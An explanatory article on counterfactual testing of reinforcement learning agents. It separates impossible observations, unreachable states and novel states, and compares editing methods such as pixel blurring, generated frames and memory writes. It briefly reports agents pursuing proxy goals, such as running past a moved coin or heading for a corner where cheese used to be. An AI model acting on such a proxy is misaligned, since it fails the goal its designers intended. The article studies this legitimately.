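# Unreachable versus merely novel states in counterfactual tests of reinforcement learning agents

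## Why edit an agent's world to find out what goal it follows?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The designers choose the reward, but they do not directly choose what the trained agent will pursue when the game changes. For example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that reliably fetched a coin at the end of each level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

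Researchers study such cases with counterfactual tests, which compare the agent's behaviour with and without an edit to its world. An edit here is any change the tester makes to what the agent receives, the state of the game, a starting layout or the rules. The conclusions researchers can draw depend on the state the edit puts the agent in, as one small game can illustrate.

### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

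The agent controls a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese on one square. On each turn it can move the mouse up, down, left or right, but a move into a wall has no effect. When the mouse reaches the cheese, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the game ends. Every other move earns 0.

The *state* is the simulator's full record of the game at one moment, consisting of the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The rules determine the next state from the current state and an action. A *level* is one starting layout, and a *level generator* is the program that produces the layouts for training or testing. Textbooks call the combination of states, actions, rules and reward a Markov decision process.

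The *policy* is the agent's way of acting. It turns whatever the agent receives into a probability for each of the four moves, and in most of the experiments that matter here a neural network does the computing. The *value* of a state is the reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward for the next move, r₁ the reward for the one after, E stands for the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and the policy walks straight to the cheese, a mouse three moves away is in a state with value 0.9² = 0.81, and a mouse ten moves away is in a state with value about 0.39. The agent doesn't receive these numbers. Many training methods have a network learn a *value estimate*, a running guess at V, and use it to judge whether a move turned out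 better than expected. A tester can read both the moves and the estimate, which can be inconsistent with each other.

The agent usually receives an *observation* rather than the state itself. In most cases, this is an image that the simulator draws from the state. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this step as a separate function between state and policy, and the policy receives only the function's output. This matters for editing because there are far more possible images than states. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on mazes of 8 by 8 squares, drawn as colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. For a given set of walls, the agent and one object can occupy at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 pairs of squares. The image has 49,152 colour values, and almost every way of setting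 them produces an image that does not show a maze. Accordingly, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do not expect an agent to play well on random pixels.

### One behaviour, two goals

Suppose the level generator always puts the cheese in the top right corner, as it did in one of the mazes on which Langosco and colleagues trained agents. The designers' *intended goal* is for the mouse to reach the cheese. But an agent that heads for the top right corner can make the same moves and collect the same rewards. Going to the corner is a *proxy goal*, one that earned reward in training only because it coincided with the intended goal. Because both goals earn the same reward, training can't push the agent from one to the other. An observer also can't tell which goal the agent follows from recordings of flawless training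 games, however many they watch.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing when every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. A maze with the cheese in the corner is one example.

They also show that the two goals need not coincide perfectly. Suppose that total reward per level runs from 0 to 1, and that the two goals can be distinguished on a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best score, this agent qualifies whenever α is no larger than ε. The theorem establishes that training can produce such an agent, but not how often it will, which depends on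 what is easier for the network to learn.

An agent's *tracked goal* is the feature or outcome that its behaviour follows when someone moves that feature. It may be the intended goal, the proxy, or something that nobody thought of. (Langosco and colleagues use the terms intended and "behavioral" objective.) Recordings of training cannot establish what the tracked goal is, because it is defined by an experiment.

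### What the word "goal" commits a tester to

These tests treat a goal as a hypothesis that predicts an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the network wants anything. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may describe a system by its goals when doing so helps them predict what it will do. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adopts this idea and defines an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well. Under this definition, the agent does not have to represent the goal internally or desire it, and several goals can fit the same behaviour.

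*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better an agent's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it pursues a goal. In its example, cheese may lie to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A forecaster who knows nothing gives each direction a probability of one half, the logarithm of which is −0.69. A forecaster who assumes the mouse is a somewhat unreliable cheese-seeker gives probabilities of 0.8 towards the cheese and 0.2 away from it, for an average logarithm of −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the hypothesis that a system pursues a goal with the hypothesis that it is a "device"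 that merely maps inputs to outputs, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which description is more probable given the behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, and so cannot be objective. They also ask how finely a goal should be described. For example, is the mouse after this piece of cheese or any cheese, and would it still go if it could only eat the cheese later? A tester who only wants to predict where the mouse will go can accept the first objection. The second is harder to dismiss, because a test can only choose among the descriptions someone thought to compare, and a finer one is always available.

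A more immediate problem is that the number scores behaviour only in situations the agent meets. If the cheese is always in the corner, "cheese" and "corner" predict the same moves and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changes in behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

### Changing one thing

The tester finds a change for which the two hypotheses predict different behavior, makes only that change, and compares the agent's behavior with and without it. In the maze, the tester could move the cheese from the top right to the bottom right and keep the walls and the starting square. The mouse should now go to the bottom right if the agent tracks the cheese, and take the old route if it tracks the corner. Without the unedited run, the tester could mistake an old habit for a response to the cheese.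 A tester who also redrew the walls would not know which change had affected the mouse's route.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers had rarely run checks of this kind. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that most affect a network's output. Only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular claim was that agents learn to aim at a gap in the bricks, and the saliency map highlighted the area around the gap. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall to see whether the highlighted area would move with the gap, as it should if the claim were right. It did not, which counts against the claim, at least as a general one.

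A comparison can also be less conclusive than it appears. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model agent a grid with two equally short routes to the goal square, and put a useless key on one of them. A matched grid had no key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, and it reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it. The key seems to attract the agent, but a habit of trying one side first could produce a similar result. Testing for this would require comparing the 67.3 per cent with how often the agent takes the same route when no key lies on it. Arghal and colleagues instead compare whole routes, which overlapped by about 66 per cent on average between the two grids. Two runs on the same grid would also differ somewhat, because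 the agent's moves are partly random.

A tester can also give the mouse the cheese instead of moving it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow and would stop if they were sure to grow anyway. In their behavioural definition, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the tester guarantees that outcome. If a mouse already has the cheese and still goes to the corner, it was not going there for the cheese. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences. Their proof assumes that the agent acts optimally under every possible intervention and changes its policy only for a strictly better result, which no one has shown of a trained network.

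### Where the edit puts the agent

To find out whether the agent is pursuing the cheese or the corner, the tester needs a situation where the cheese is somewhere other than the corner. Training included few or no such situations, which is why the agent's goal is unclear. The edit that makes the test informative therefore also takes the agent outside its training, where no reward shaped the network's behavior. If the mouse then runs to the corner, the agent may be tracking the corner. If it moves back and forth in a dead end, the agent may be tracking the cheese badly or not tracking anything.

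Arghal and colleagues note that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the environment is fully observable, the observer can design new environments at will, the agent maximises some utility, and it generalises perfectly to every new environment. The last condition rules out the difficulty, imperfect generalisation, by assumption.

Even an agent that maximises its utility can be unpredictable under an edit. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly what each one does in the patients it has seen. It then meets patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. The paper gives two models of the world that the AI might have learned, both consistent with everything observed so far. With blood pressure fixed, one model gives the first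 treatment an average payoff of 0.2 and the second 0.8, while the other gives them 0.8 and 0.4. With the same goal, the AI would choose the second treatment under one model and the first under the other. A surprising reaction to an edit may therefore come from what the agent has learned about how the world works rather than from a different goal.

An edit can also make an agent's behaviour break down. Witty and colleagues trained an agent on Amidar, an arcade game that rewards the player for travelling along each line segment of a grid for the first time. When they started the game with one segment already filled in, the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change should have made the level slightly easier to finish. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, but that isn't evidence that its goal was to stay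 there.

Agents can still behave consistently outside training. Brown and Young trained agents on mazes with one rewarded object, then tested them on mazes with two objects, where the training reward mostly had no bearing on which to choose. For each agent, they gave every object a single score. In 89.7 per cent of the pairs held back for checking, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

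An edit in these experiments can produce an image that matches no possible game state, a state that play can never reach, or an ordinary state that was missing from training. The tester cannot tell which from the agent's reaction alone.

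## How do impossible observations, unreachable states and novel states differ?

In a very small game, a tester can list every state, then count how many can be reached through play and how many of those the agent never encountered in training.

### A corridor with 20 states

The corridor has five cells in a row. The agent starts in cell 1 and can step left or right. Cell 2 holds a key, which the agent picks up on entering and never loses. Cell 4 has a door that opens permanently when the agent enters with the key. While the door is closed, an agent without the key cannot enter. Cell 5 is the exit, where the agent gets its reward and the game ends.

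The simulator stores the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open, so there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states. Suppose the agent only took the direct route from cell 1 to cell 5 during training. The states then fall into the following groups.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key, door closed | visited (start) | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable |
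| Key, door closed | novel | visited | visited | unreachable | unreachable |
| Key, door open | novel | novel | novel | visited | visited |
| No key, door open | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable |

Nine states are reachable, and the direct route visits five of them. The agent could reach the other four by turning round. Returning to cell 1 with the key before opening the door gives one state, and walking back through cells 3, 2 and 1 after opening it gives three. The remaining 11 states are unreachable. In nine of these, the agent has no key even though it is in or beyond cell 2 or the door is already open. In the other two, it has the key and is in or beyond the doorway while the door is still closed.

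A picture of the corridor with two agents in it does not fit anywhere in the table. The simulator stores only one agent position, so none of the 20 states could produce that picture.

Let S be the set of all states the simulator can hold, S₀ the set of permitted starting states, and O(o | s) the probability that state s produces observation o.

- An observation o is impossible if O(o | s) = 0 for every s in S.
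- A state s is unreachable from S₀ if every policy, from every start in S₀, has zero probability of ever visiting s.
- A state s is novel if it is reachable from S₀ and the agent did not visit it in training.

An observation is impossible only if no state in S, reachable or unreachable, produces it. A picture of the agent in cell 3 with no key and an open door is therefore a possible observation, although no game starting from cell 1 will show it. Whether an observation is impossible also depends on what the tester counts as the environment. Witty and colleagues note that a claim about Amidar needs rules for Amidar's players and enemies, while a claim about all Atari games would also need rules for things like the paddle in Breakout. A Breakout screen is therefore an impossible observation if the environment is Amidar alone, but not if it includes all Atari games.

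An unreachable state can also produce an ordinary observation. If the corridor's picture left out the key, the agent in cell 3 would receive the same image with or without it. An agent that acts only on the current image would behave the same way in both cases, so the edit would test nothing.

### Why reachability matters for a goal test

The agent could have met any of the four novel states with longer or more varied training, and the reward would then have favoured policies that get to the exit from there. No amount of training from cell 1 could put the agent in cell 3 without the key, so the reward could not favour policies that get to the exit from that state.

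Some goals lead to different behavior only in unreachable states. For example, one agent might head for the exit and fetch the key only if it needs it, while another always collects the key before leaving. They make the same moves in all nine reachable states, because the agent lacks the key only at the start, where both go right. In the unreachable state where the agent is in cell 3 with no key and an open door, the first agent should go right and the second left.

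Researchers can drop unreachable states for other purposes. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies how an agent can learn to reach a set of target states with the highest possible probability. It assumes that every state is reachable from the initial state, because discarding unreachable states doesn't change the probabilities of reaching the targets. If someone testing an agent's goals in the corridor did the same, they would discard every state that distinguishes the exit-seeker from the key-collector.

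### Two published definitions of reachability

Witty and colleagues sort states by how likely an agent is to reach them, using a small threshold α. A state is *on-policy* if the trained agent visits it with probability greater than α under its own policy. It is *off-policy* if the agent does not, but would under some other policy. Every other state in S is *unreachable*.

They illustrate this with a grid in which the agent starts at a fixed square and moves one column to the right every turn, either straight or diagonally, so it can never reach the upper left corner. That corner is still a valid position, and an agent placed there could reach the goal.

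An off-policy state is one the agent doesn't reach under its current policy, but it isn't novel if the agent visited it during training. For example, a learner that began with random moves would very probably have stepped back from cell 2 to cell 1 with the key at some point. That state would be off-policy for the trained agent, but not novel. Witty and colleagues point out that an evaluator without access to the training games can't know which off-policy states the agent has already met. To call a state novel, the evaluator needs a record of training or some other guarantee that the agent was never there.

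The threshold matters most when the agent's moves are partly random. Suppose the corridor agent steps the wrong way 1 per cent of the time. It then has some chance of visiting every reachable state, so with α = 0 all nine would be on-policy. With α = 0.05, the five states on the direct route are on-policy and the other four are off-policy, since the agent reaches each of those four in roughly 1 per cent of games or fewer.

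*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) defines a state as reachable if some sequence of actions, starting from one of the training levels, has a non-zero probability of ending in it, and sets no threshold. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) keeps this definition and adapts it to continuous states, such as the angle of a robot's arm. The probability of hitting one exact angle may be zero, so the adapted definition requires only that some sequence of actions gets arbitrarily close to it.

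The two definitions can give different results when an event is rare. Suppose the key slips from the agent's grasp on 1 per cent of its entries into cell 2. The agent could then be in cell 2 or cell 3 without the key, with the door closed. Both states are reachable under Weltevrede and colleagues' definition, which brings the total to 11. An agent that gets hold of the key keeps it, so no policy can make either state more likely than 1 per cent. The total therefore remains nine under Witty and colleagues' definition with α = 0.05.

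Theorists have practical reasons for using a probability threshold. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a state δ-significant if some policy reaches it at a given step with a probability greater than δ. Its algorithm is guaranteed to collect data from all such states, but the amount of exploration this takes grows in proportion to 1/δ, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the guarantee covered every state with a non-zero probability, there would be no upper limit on the exploration needed. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines unreachable states with a similar threshold, and redirects every move into one of them to a single dead-end state. A tester who can set the simulator's state directly doesn't have to find rare states by playing, and so doesn't need a threshold to limit exploration.

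Both papers define reachability separately for each step of the game, which matters if the simulator stores a move counter. The corridor agent can't be in cell 4 before its third move. If the counter is part of the state, an edit that starts a game in cell 4 with the key and an open door produces an unreachable state, even though the position, key and door are the same as in every winning game.

The two groups give a similar reason for separating reachable states from unreachable ones. With enough exploration, an agent that merely stored the best move for each state in a table could fill in the table for every reachable state. It could then play perfectly in all of them without generalising. Only tests in unreachable states can show that such an agent has not generalised. But both groups measured how well agents play, not which goals they follow.

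### Getting back to familiar ground

Weltevrede and colleagues show in their 2023 paper that an agent in a reachable state can't move to an unreachable one. If one sequence of actions leads from a start state to state A, and another leads from A to state B, then the two together lead from the start state to B. But an agent placed in an unreachable state can move to a reachable one, a case that their 2026 paper sets aside.

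In the corridor, an agent in cell 3 with no key and a closed door can get the key and return to the direct route by taking one step left. It can return within a few steps from any of the eight unreachable states in which the game is not already over. If a tester puts the agent in one of these states and it eventually reaches the exit, it may have made most of its moves in states it knew from training. The tester can learn much more about how the agent responds to the edit from its first moves than from whether it reaches the exit.

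Other edits last for the whole game. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) uses a small cross-shaped grid in which each of four training levels has its own background colour. No action changes the background, so an agent that starts on a white background, a colour not used in training, will never see a familiar state.

### Which starts are permitted?

Witty and colleagues could mostly ignore this question because every game of Amidar begins with the player and enemies in the same positions. In games with many levels, whether a state is novel or unreachable can depend on the answer.

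Weltevrede and colleagues count a state as reachable only if the agent can get to it from the start of a training level. Their main test environment is Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms in which the agent must walk to a goal square. The agent can walk and turn, but it can't move the doorways or the goal. A new level is therefore reachable if and only if some training level has the same doorways and the same goal square.

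Few levels meet that condition. In the 2023 version, each room is three squares by three. If each of the four inner walls has a doorway in one of three places, and the goal can be on any of the 36 room squares, there are 3⁴ × 36 = 2,916 combinations. The 40 training levels cover at most 40 of them. If the generator draws all combinations equally often, at least 98.6 per cent of new levels will be unreachable in this sense, even though they come from the same generator and look no stranger than the training levels.

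*Explore-Go* applies the definition to Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game, then played 100 levels drawn from the full range. Weltevrede and colleagues treated all the test levels as unreachable because the range is so large and diverse. They still call the test in-distribution, meaning the training and test levels come from the same source.

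Even under this definition, some new levels are reachable. In several simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, levels differ only in the robot's initial pose. The robot can move from any pose to any other, so Weltevrede and colleagues count all levels of these tasks as reachable from one another. In tasks such as Reacher, where levels also differ in the position of a target that the robot can't move, they count new levels as unreachable.

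A tester could instead permit every start that the level generator can produce, or every start that the rules of the game allow. Suppose the corridor's generator can place the agent in cell 1 or cell 3, always without the key and with the door closed, but training used only cell 1. Suppose also that the rules allow an open door at the start. The counts then depend on which starts the tester permits.

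| Permitted starts | Reachable | Novel | Unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training level | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| The generator's whole range | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Any legal start | 14 | 9 | 6 |

The state that distinguishes the exit-seeker from the key-collector has the agent in cell 3 with no key and an open door. This state is unreachable in the first two rows and novel in the third, although the agent and its behaviour are the same in all three. The six states that remain unreachable in the last row conflict with the rules themselves, because the agent is either in cell 2 without having picked up the key or in or beyond a closed door.

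A claim that a state is unreachable is incomplete unless it specifies the permitted starting states. "Unreachable from the training levels" means that the state could never have occurred during training on those levels. "Unreachable from any legal start" is a stronger claim, but it depends on which starts the tester counts as legal. If the tester counts every state the simulator can hold as a legal start, no state is unreachable.

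### Changed rules

Some edits change which state follows an action without changing the states themselves. Suppose a tester swaps the corridor's controls, so that the action for "right" moves the agent left. The same nine states are reachable and their pictures are unchanged. A trained agent in cell 1 will choose "right", bump into the wall and stay where it is, so it fails completely without ever meeting a novel state.

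Other rule changes alter which states are reachable, as the slippery key did. Witty and colleagues exclude such changes from their partition and call them transfer learning. They reason that after an edit to a state, an agent can return to familiar states and use the policy it learned there. But if the rules have changed, the old policy may be wrong even in those states.

The distinction between a state and a rule depends partly on how one describes the game. The doorways in Four Rooms determine which moves succeed, so one could say that two levels with different doorways have different rules. Weltevrede and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that if the observation contains everything that affects the rules and the reward, one can instead treat all the levels as a single game with one set of rules, in which levels differ only in their starting states. The doorways can be part of the state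 because they are visible, while the swapped controls are invisible and so remain a change of rules. If a coloured light in the corridor showed which way the controls worked, the tester could treat the swap as an edit to the state.

### Missing by rule or missing by chance

Epidemiologists draw a similar distinction. To estimate a treatment's effect from medical records, they need both treated and untreated people of every relevant kind, a requirement called *positivity*. In 2010, Westreich and Cole distinguished two ways it can fail, and Zivich, Cole and Westreich return to the distinction in *Positivity* (2022).

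In a structural (or deterministic) violation, some group of people could not have received the treatment, or could not have gone without it. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. Current guidelines generally rule out clot-dissolving drugs for them, so records can't show what the drugs would have done. In a chance (or random) violation, members of the group could have received the treatment, but none of those in the sample did. Oakes, Messer and Mason (2010), in *Messer et al. Respond to "Positivity in Practice"*, explain that more data can fix only chance violations.

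The corridor has both kinds of missing state. In every reachable state with an open door, the agent has the key, so recordings of play from cell 1 can never show what it does with an open door and no key. This corresponds to a structural violation. Recordings of the direct route also don't show the agent in cell 3 with the key and an open door, but a policy that sometimes turned back would reach that state, much as a larger sample would supply the missing observations in a chance violation.

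A researcher may not be able to tell from the data alone whether a missing observation was impossible or just didn't occur in the sample. Zivich and colleagues give an invented sample in which all 15 people in one group received the treatment. Perhaps nobody in that group could go without it, or perhaps each person had a 1 per cent chance of doing so. In the second case, a sample of 15 would contain no untreated person about 86 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86). Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by using background knowledge. A tester with the simulator's code has more information, and in a small game can list all the reachable states.

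The boundary between the two kinds is not always sharp, which is why Witty and colleagues used a threshold. Doctors occasionally give penicillin to allergic patients, so the probability of treatment is not exactly zero, but Zivich and colleagues still treat the gap as structural. Their formal condition requires every probability to be at least some small number ε. Oakes and colleagues add that the rare exceptions may be poor substitutes for everyone else. Rich people who choose to live in poor neighbourhoods, for example, are unlike most rich people. A simulated state doesn't have this problem, because it is the full record of the game. An agent that lost the key through a one-in-a-hundred slip is in exactly the same state as one that a tester put there, though an agent with memory might respond differently in the two cases.

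Gaps in an agent's recordings differ from gaps in medical records in two ways. First, a larger sample of patients will tend to fill a gap that arose by chance, but more recordings of the same agent may not. If the trained policy always takes the direct route, a million more games will visit the same five states, so filling the gap requires a different policy. Second, a tester can create the missing case by putting the agent in cell 3 without the key, opening the door and watching what it does, whereas an epidemiologist can't change when a patient arrived.

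The behavior the tester sees there may still depend more on the learning method than on the reward. Zivich and colleagues describe using a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method, to estimate how likely each person in their invented sample was to receive the treatment. With one setting of the algorithm, the results are close to those of a simple statistical model. With another setting and the same sample, the method can assign a probability of zero in the group that has no untreated people, and the treatment's effect then can't be calculated because the calculation divides by zero.

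## Which kind of departure does each editing method produce?

If a tester edits the state and lets the simulator render the image, the resulting observation is always possible. Editing the image directly can produce an impossible observation. If the tester edits neither and only chooses different actions, the agent stays within the set of reachable states. The method therefore narrows down the kind of departure, but often leaves two or three candidates.

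### Editing the image

Most image edits remove information from a small patch. To make a saliency map, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur the image around one pixel and measure how much the network's output changes. If I is the original image, A a blurred copy, and M a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades to 0 around it, the edited image is

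I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. They repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down, so an image of 80 by 80 pixels yields 256 edited copies.

They chose a blur because the network may react to the edges and colour of a plain grey square. Blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain, but Pong never draws a blurred ball, so the result is still an impossible observation. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that some agents mistook the blurred patch for their target. It instead filled the patch from an average of many recorded frames, which is less distracting but generally doesn't show any single state either. Researchers still use the blur. For example, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts it to a network's inner layers.

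Atrey and colleagues object that such edits bypass the process that turns a state into pixels, and they extend this objection to finding an object in the image and painting over it with the background colour. That seems too sweeping, because painting over an object can produce a picture of either a reachable or an unreachable state. If a tester paints over a brick at the bottom of the wall in Breakout, the picture can match what the game draws after the ball has knocked out that brick. If the brick is in the middle of an intact wall, the simulator could still hold and draw a state without it, but the ball could never have reached that brick.

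A genuine frame of Amidar can lack an enemy that is still in the game. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) point out in *Toybox* that Atari consoles draw only some of the moving objects in each frame, to save computation.

Pasting things in is riskier. In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) considered two computer vision methods that replace or fill in regions of an image, and judged that both would easily violate the rules of Atari games. Editing an image also doesn't change the game's underlying state, so an erased brick reappears in the next frame unless the tester paints over it again.

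### Generating frames with a neural network

Olson and colleagues instead trained networks to draw whole frames, to show people what would have to be different for an agent to choose another action. Their training data came from 40 million steps of the agent's play, with some random moves mixed in. One network compresses a frame into 16 numbers, and its training discourages it from keeping information that reveals the agent's choice of action. A second network, the generator, redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. To make a counterfactual frame, they look for a small change to the agent's internal activity that favours the new action, and feed the resulting probabilities to the generator.

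The generator outputs pixels with no underlying state. One of its frames from Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, contains two submarines. Olson and colleagues call this frame unrealistic.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler design. It sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then trains an image-translation network to convert frames from one group to another. Training penalises frames that a second network can tell from real ones, and changes that the first network can't undo when it converts the frame back. This pushes the output towards frames that look real, but a frame can look real even if the game couldn't draw it. Agents switched to the intended action in 46 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the agent. Some participants in a user study complained of visual artifacts.

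The agent receives four successive frames at a time so that it can detect motion, but the generator makes only one, which Huber and colleagues copy four times. If the ghosts in Pac-Man are moving, four identical frames are an impossible observation even when the single frame is flawless.

More recent generators learn how the game unfolds. *Look Back* (2026) trains one on Chrome's dinosaur game, where obstacles appear at random whatever the player does. The generator keeps the same obstacles, changes the player's action and generates what would have followed. A perfect version would generate only reachable states, since the player could have taken the other action. The paper scores its frames on four criteria, including realism and how little they change, but none tests whether play could lead to the frame.

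*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists five works that offer counterfactual states and singles out one, RACCER, whose states the agent could reach by its own actions. RACCER searches through action sequences, so it needs access to the running game, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes, whereas a generator needs only recorded frames.

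### Writing to a console's memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so testers alter the state of the original games by writing to the console's memory. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides a collection of such edits. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and giving them all the same value makes the cars travel in line.

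Some writes have almost no effect. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 does not, and the program overwrites the new value on the next step.

Editing cell 21 alone can produce three kinds of departure. The opponent's program moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. If a tester writes to the cell once and puts the paddle at a height it could have reached while following the ball, the resulting state is reachable, and it is novel if training missed it. If the tester instead puts the paddle farther from the ball than it could get under the program, the state is unreachable. In the "lazy enemy" variation of Delfosse and colleagues, the tester rewrites the cell at every step while the ball travels towards the agent, so that the paddle stands still. Each frame may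 look like ordinary Pong, but the rules have changed because the opponent no longer moves as it used to. The changed rules can also lead to positions that the original game would never have produced.

By 2025 HackAtari had grown to more than 224 variations of more than 33 games, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). In one variation, the shields in Space Invaders sit one or three pixels to the right of their usual place. No move in the game shifts a shield, so the state is unreachable from the normal start. In another, Ms Pac-Man begins in a different maze. If players ordinarily get to that maze by finishing the first, the layout is reachable, and it is novel only if the agent never got that far in training. A reader therefore can't determine which kind of departure a test involved just from knowing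 that it used HackAtari.

### Setting variables in a purpose-built simulator

With a simulator written for experiments, testers don't have to search for memory cells. Toybox reimplements Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, and lets a tester pause a game at any point, export its state, edit it and resume. Tosch and colleagues distinguish "State" variables, which may change from frame to frame, such as the position of the ball, from "Config" variables, which a game normally fixes at the start, such as how the enemies move. Roughly, editing State changes the situation, while editing Config can change the rules.

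Edits to State usually produce unreachable states, sometimes unintentionally. One Toybox experiment tests whether agents aim to finish a tunnel through the Breakout wall. For each brick in turn, it removes all the others in the same column. If the remaining brick is not the top one, the bricks above it are gone even though the ball could not have got past it. If it is the top one, play might produce the same wall, but only if the ball can come in steeply enough to clear the column without hitting the bricks on either side. The experiment therefore produces many unreachable states and a few that a tester can't classify without further work.

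Witty and colleagues built Intervenidar, a similar simulator for Amidar alone, specifically to produce unreachable states. Before play begins, they remove one to four enemies, move an enemy up to 20 steps along its path, add a line segment to the board, fill in one to four segments, or start the player somewhere else.

The program can also undo such an edit. By default, the enemies in Amidar follow a table that gives their position at each time step. Tosch and colleagues explain that an enemy moved by a tester jumps back to its place in the table on the next step. To make the move last, the tester must first change the game's rules so that the enemies' movement depends on where they are. The agent may then react to the new position, the new rule or both.

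### Changing the level or the player

A tester can also change the program that generates the starting layouts instead of editing the running game. The Procgen maze is the usual example. In training, the generator put the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested the agent on mazes with the cheese anywhere. These layouts are unreachable from the training levels because the mouse can't move the cheese, but they count as merely novel if the tester permits every start the wider generator can produce.

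"Reachable" can describe the goal as well as the state, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. The maze editor of Abdel Sadek and colleagues adds or removes a wall or moves the mouse's starting square, which may cut the mouse off from the cheese. The cheese is then unreachable, whether or not the state is. Such a level is a poor test of goals, because an agent that pursues the cheese and one that doesn't will both fail to get it. Ordinary generators can also produce a small share of unsolvable levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, reports that more than 99 per cent of levels in each game are solvable but does not guarantee that every level is.

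The last method needs no editing tools. Someone or something else plays for a while, and then the agent takes over. Witty and colleagues had the agent make 10 or 20 random moves in the middle of a game. They also took positions from games played by four humans and by other trained agents. They drew these positions from between 100 and 900 steps into a game.

A handover under the original rules and from a permitted start always gives a reachable state, because legal moves led there. The state need not be novel, though, especially to an agent that began its training games with 50 random moves, as one of the tested agents did. The tester also has little control over how the state differs from the agent's usual ones. A position from a human game can differ in the locations of the player and enemies and in the filled segments all at once, so the tester can't attribute a change in behaviour to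 any one difference.

### Methods and kinds compared

| Method | Usual result | Other possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring or masking pixels | Impossible observation | No change, if the patch was plain background |
| Erasing or pasting objects in the image | Impossible observation | A picture of an unreachable or reachable state |
| Generating a frame with a neural network | Impossible observation, often a subtle one | A picture of an unreachable or reachable state |
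| Writing to memory once | Unreachable state | Novel state, familiar state, or an edit that the game undoes |
| Writing to memory at every step | Changed rules | Unreachable states as a consequence |
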